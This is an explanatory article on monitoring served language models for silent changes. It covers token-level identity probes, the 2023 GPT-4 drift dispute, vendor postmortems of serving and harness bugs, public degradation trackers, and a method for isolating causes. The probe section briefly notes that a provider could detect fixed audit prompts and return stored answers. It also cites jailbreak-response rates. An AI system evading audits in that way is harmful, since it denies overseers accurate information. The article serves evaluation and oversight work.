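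Fewer requests are often enough. With ten answers per list, the audit reached the right decision 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3, averaged over honest service and 15 possible substitutes. With 50, it was right more than 99.5% of the time for all four models examined. In simulations based on stored answers, five answers per list were enough to identify the substitute 98% of the time, if it was one of the 15 candidates.

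Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used similar questions to tell 165 models apart. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often. With eight questions and about 120 requests, the test rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors, at the threshold where these two rates are equal (the *equal error rate*). Using all 40 combinations of question and language reduced this rate to 7.3%. Errors were more frequent than in the relay test, perhaps partly because Bruckner's reference had at most 15 answers per question.

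These tests suit occasional identity checks better than continuous monitoring. Hourly relay audits would cost roughly $26 to $420 a year per endpoint at the prices Miao and colleagues report. Their experiments replaced one model with another, so they do not show whether the test would detect light retraining or compression.

The effect of changed settings on the relay test depends on the model. Miao and colleagues kept the claimed model running but altered its instructions or sampling settings. With mild alterations, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% when the instructions restricted the style or format of its answers.

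### Where single-token tests fail

If a provider hides a reasoning model's chain of thought, the evaluator cannot see the first token the model generates. This made B3IT unusable on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints. On other reasoning endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used the first word of the visible reasoning, but some of these endpoints required a budget of hundreds of reasoning tokens per request. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning users cannot turn off, and some flagship endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning. The evidence for single-token tests therefore comes mostly from models that answer directly.

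Across 93 endpoints, the number of requests needed to find a border input approached a limit as the temperature fell towards zero, then jumped to a different value at exactly zero. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin doubts that special rules for temperature zero fully explain the jump. The way the software handles exact ties between tokens may contribute. At a tiny positive temperature it picks between tied tokens at random, but at zero it may always pick the one that comes first in its list.

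If so, B3IT at temperature zero depends largely on hardware noise to make answers vary. On a deterministic server, each prompt would give the same token every time, and the search would find no border inputs. On an ordinary server, a new mixture of machines or a different load could change how often each of two tied tokens appears, even if the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues count any such lasting shift as a change worth disclosing.

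Providers could also recognize a fixed prompt such as "x" and return stored answers to it. Border inputs are harder to anticipate because the evaluator can keep finding new ones. Bruckner argues that questions about random numbers or colours are easy to reword, but does not test whether rewording preserves the results.

Like other measures of distance between outputs, these methods don't show whether quality has changed. Log probability tracking can detect training on a single conversation, even if no user would notice a difference. It might also miss a provider shortening answers at busy times, because the first token could stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend it as a cheap, frequent check, followed by a fuller investigation when it detects a change.

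## When does a detected change matter, and what caused it?

An alarm from a cheap probe shows only that something has changed. Deciding whether the change matters takes different evidence from deciding whether the model, the servers, the harness or the grader caused it. In public disputes about AI systems getting worse, people have often confused these two questions.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

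An early dispute of this kind concerned *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the paper's first version, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this a complete reversal in apparent accuracy. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability.

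Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and the update had only changed which answer the model guessed.

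Chen and colleagues' revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites:

| GPT-4 version | Primes recognised | Composites recognised | Overall accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 638 characters |
| June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 4 characters |

The March version's 84% may not reflect real skill, because these composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They came from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. This does not prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule, but it fits the critics' view that the model wasn't checking for divisors.

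Anyone who used that prompt would still have seen the fall. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the June version usually gave only an answer. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the original gap came from the March version's better use of the instruction.

The code results also depended on the scoring. Chen and colleagues asked for code-only solutions to 50 easy programming problems. The share of solutions that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the automatic judge rejected. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The change was a serious problem for a company whose software ran the output directly, but somebody who copied code from a chat window probably got better code than before.

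Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a given one. They found no evidence of lost capability, but accept that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much by breaking prompts and programs that used to work.

Results on other tasks changed in different directions. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and from 78% to 31% with a well-known jailbreak prompt, both changes a safety evaluator would welcome. Its accuracy on a 340-question medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two versions' answers are not paired by question. Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary variation for GPT-3.5. The model changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions, but only 2.8% to 7.0% when they ran the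 same version twice.

### Faults that affect a small share of requests

The 2023 study compared two dated versions, so everyone knew that the model had changed. In August 2025, users complained about Claude models that Anthropic had not knowingly altered. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs:

- **Misrouting.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
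- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made very unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
- **Lost tokens.** In late August, new code exposed a compiler bug on the same type of chip. A fast search for the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

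Anthropic's first explanation was narrower. The company attributed 56.5 hours of poor quality in Claude Opus 4.1 to an update of its serving software, which it had already reversed, as the software developer Willison recorded at the time. The update was a real cause, but Sonnet 4 requests were still going to the wrong servers.

A fault of this kind barely moves an average, because

fall in average score = share of attempts affected × loss on those attempts

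Suppose the fault lowers the success rate by 20 points on the attempts it affects. The table shows how many new runs of the earlier 50-item test, with its well-measured baseline of 58%, give an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

| Share of attempts affected | Fall in the average | New runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 3,800 |
| 5% | 1 point | 98 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 100% | 20 points | 1 |

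Even if every affected attempt failed, the average would fall by only 0.5 points with 0.8% of attempts affected, and by 9.3 points with 16% affected. The real loss was probably much smaller, since Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Some users fared much worse than the average suggests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. One user could therefore have repeated problems while another noticed none, which made their reports seem to contradict each other.

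Splitting the results by server avoids this dilution. If the evaluator sends one run of the 50-item test to the long-input servers and one to the ordinary servers, the expected difference is the full 20 points, with a standard error of about 5. These 100 attempts would almost certainly reveal the fault, whereas detecting it in the overall average at a share of 0.8% would take about 190,000 attempts.

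Outside evaluators usually can't choose a server, but they can compare platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the TPU faults affected neither platform. On Anthropic's own service, faulty requests would still be mixed with healthy ones, so the comparison would work much better in the worst hour than in early August.

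Evaluators can also count a symptom that should almost never occur. If a fault puts Thai characters into one English answer in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but the fault would hardly change the average score. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

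Users complained about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers tested each type of hardware separately and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which they removed. They also modelled how hourly user retention varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team found no single large cause and attributed the complaints to several small faults and changes in how people used the product. For example, a growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, and the model became less accurate when this happened repeatedly in one session.

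### Faults outside the model

A model can work normally while the product built around it gets worse. After more complaints in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) identified three changes to the product:

| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | April 7 |
| March 26 | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | April 10 |
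| April 16 | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in the final response | April 20 |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort after internal evaluations showed slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic had misjudged how much the drop in quality mattered, even though its evaluations had detected it.

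Typical benchmarks don't cover the conditions that triggered the deleted-reasoning bug. The software should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it did so on every later turn. Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. A typical benchmark starts each item in a new session and finishes it without the hour's pause needed to trigger the bug, so more runs would only give a more precise estimate of how Claude Code performs in unaffected sessions. Two unrelated experiments also hid the problem from Anthropic's staff, who took more than a week to find the cause.

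The original evaluations showed no regression from the word limits over several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to measure each line's effect on a broader set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the word limits.

That result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or their error bars. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The change was also easy to reverse, so the company had good reason to act before it was certain.

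All three changes left the API untouched, so a probe that queried the model directly could correctly have reported no change. Monitoring the servers, as Anthropic had promised after the 2025 bugs, might not have helped either. Session logs can cover this gap because they record the product as people use it. *Mystery solved* (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files that Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, carried out before Anthropic confirmed the faults. However, changes in people's work from week to week can look like changes in the agent.

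Codex had a similar hidden fault, which *Ghost in the Codex Machine* by Fitch traces to a security measure that removed certain settings before Codex ran a command. Without those settings, some programs could not find their fast mathematical libraries or the graphics processor, and silently used slower methods. In Fitch's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault shipped on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43, and lasted until January 2026.

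In its investigation, OpenAI had tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including versions from before and after the fault. Its evaluations missed the problem, probably because it appeared only on computers with particular library arrangements. Fitch found it by running the same command inside and outside Codex and comparing the settings each run received.

### A public tracker and a month's decline

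In response to the September 2025 postmortem, the company MarginLab built a public tracker that runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a software engineering test. In late January 2026, qwesr123 announced in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the score had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the previous month, about 4 points, from 58% to 54%.

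A co-author of the original SWE-bench objected that when 50 tasks are run only once a day, much of the change in scores is due to chance. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many attempts. The tracker's operator estimated that the existing runs would cost $100 to $150 a day at API prices, so the larger version would cost roughly $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

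The objection is right about daily results but weaker for a monthly average. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the tracker's significance thresholds in spring 2026 as 13.8 points for a day's 50 attempts, 4.8 for 350 attempts and 2.3 for a month's 1,400. A 4-point fall would therefore not be significant in a day's results but would be over a month, provided the baseline is accurate.

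Bjarnason and colleagues measured a run-to-run spread of typically 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 4.7 points on 50 tasks. If the baseline and the new average each contain 30 runs of 50 tasks, a 4-point fall is 3.3 standard errors. If the baseline contains only five runs and the new average still contains 30, the same fall is about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the tasks stay the same.

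A member of the Claude Code team then confirmed a harness fault, which Anthropic had introduced on January 26 and reversed on January 28. Some readers saw this as confirmation of the tracker's result. But two bad days in a 30-day average can lower it by at most

58 × 2/30 ≈ 3.9 points

even if Claude Code failed every task on both days. A 10-point loss on those days would lower the monthly average by only 0.7 points. The public chart began on January 8, and if the average covered only those 22 days, the pass rate would still have had to fall to 14% on both days to explain the decline. The confirmed fault therefore cannot plausibly account for the whole fall. The rest may have come from chance, an inaccurate baseline or another change that nobody has identified.

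The tracker cannot separate these possibilities. According to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the newest leading model. This suits users who want to know how the current product performs, but the model and the harness can change together. The harness can affect scores a lot. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, switching from a plain command-line harness to OpenAI's Codex harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points and GPT-5's by 25. A second daily series with a fixed version of Claude Code would show whether a decline came with the Claude Code updates.

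Later claims from 2026 have the same weakness. Brown reports in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* that Claude Code's pass rate fell from a baseline of about 65% with Opus 4.7 to about 52%. Brown offers no confirmed cause, and sells a service that lets customers switch between models. The 52% is one day's result. Over 95 days, daily tests at the 5% level would give almost five false alarms on average, although Brown describes the decline as lasting about a week.

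A Japanese article, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, examines complaints that Claude Opus 4.8 got worse after June 12, 2026, when two stronger Claude models went offline. It separates complaints made soon after Opus 4.8's release from later ones, so that earlier problems do not count as evidence of a change in June. It rejects the claim that Anthropic secretly replaced the model's parameters, which would contradict the company's official information. Changes to the serving software, system prompt or reasoning effort remain possible causes, as does automatic switching to another model, but the article does not establish which, if any, was responsible.

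### Finding the cause

An evaluator who has stored the old outputs and recorded the old configuration can narrow down the cause with a series of comparisons:

1. **Regrade the old outputs.** If the current grader gives them different scores from before, the grading has changed. Inspecting the new failures can also reveal a formatting problem like the one in GPT-4's code.
2. **Rerun the old configuration.** The evaluator restores the old harness, prompts and settings, and alternates its runs with runs of the current configuration. Both then face the same server conditions. If only the current configuration scores poorly, the cause lies in something that differs between them. If both score poorly, the cause is something they share, such as the served model or the machine that runs its commands.
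3. **Change one component at a time.** The evaluator keeps the grader and harness fixed while changing the model, then keeps the model fixed while changing the harness version, system prompt or reasoning effort.
4. **Compare providers and servers.** The same model version, harness and items should give similar scores everywhere. A fall at one provider suggests a fault in its servers or settings, especially if the providers' scores matched before.
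5. **Recreate the users' conditions.** Complaints may concern resumed sessions, long conversations, busy hours or particular computers that the standard test leaves out.

Changing one component at a time can miss an effect that comes from a combination of changes. Anthropic found that the word limits hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes. The evaluator should therefore test a suspected change both by adding it to the old configuration and by removing it from the new one. If removing it restores the score but adding it to the old configuration has no effect, the change probably does harm only in combination with something else.

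Each comparison also needs enough runs. In the 50-item example, reliably detecting a 4-point difference between two configurations takes 13 runs of each, or 650 attempts per configuration. Testing only the affected items can take far fewer attempts. If the whole 4-point drop comes from five items whose success rates each fell by 40 points, about five attempts per item with each configuration are enough. The evaluator must choose these items from earlier results and test them with new runs, because items that did badly by chance will usually do better when rerun, even if nothing has been fixed.

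A commercial provider can change things that an outside evaluator cannot restore. For example, an old version of a coding agent may still run on the evaluator's computer, but it will send its requests to the provider's current servers. The evaluator can still distinguish problems in the product from problems in the model by comparing the product with direct API access. In April 2026, such a comparison could have shown that the product was faulty while the model was normal. The sensitive probes described earlier can also show whether the served model's outputs have shifted.

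The strongest evidence for a cause is that introducing it reproduces the problem and removing it ends the problem. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it had only user reports consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 it could not reproduce the fault. It still reversed the change for all three models, which was sensible because the reversal had little downside. But a later improvement in Sonnet 4 would not have shown that the bug was responsible, because Anthropic was fixing the misrouting at about the same time.
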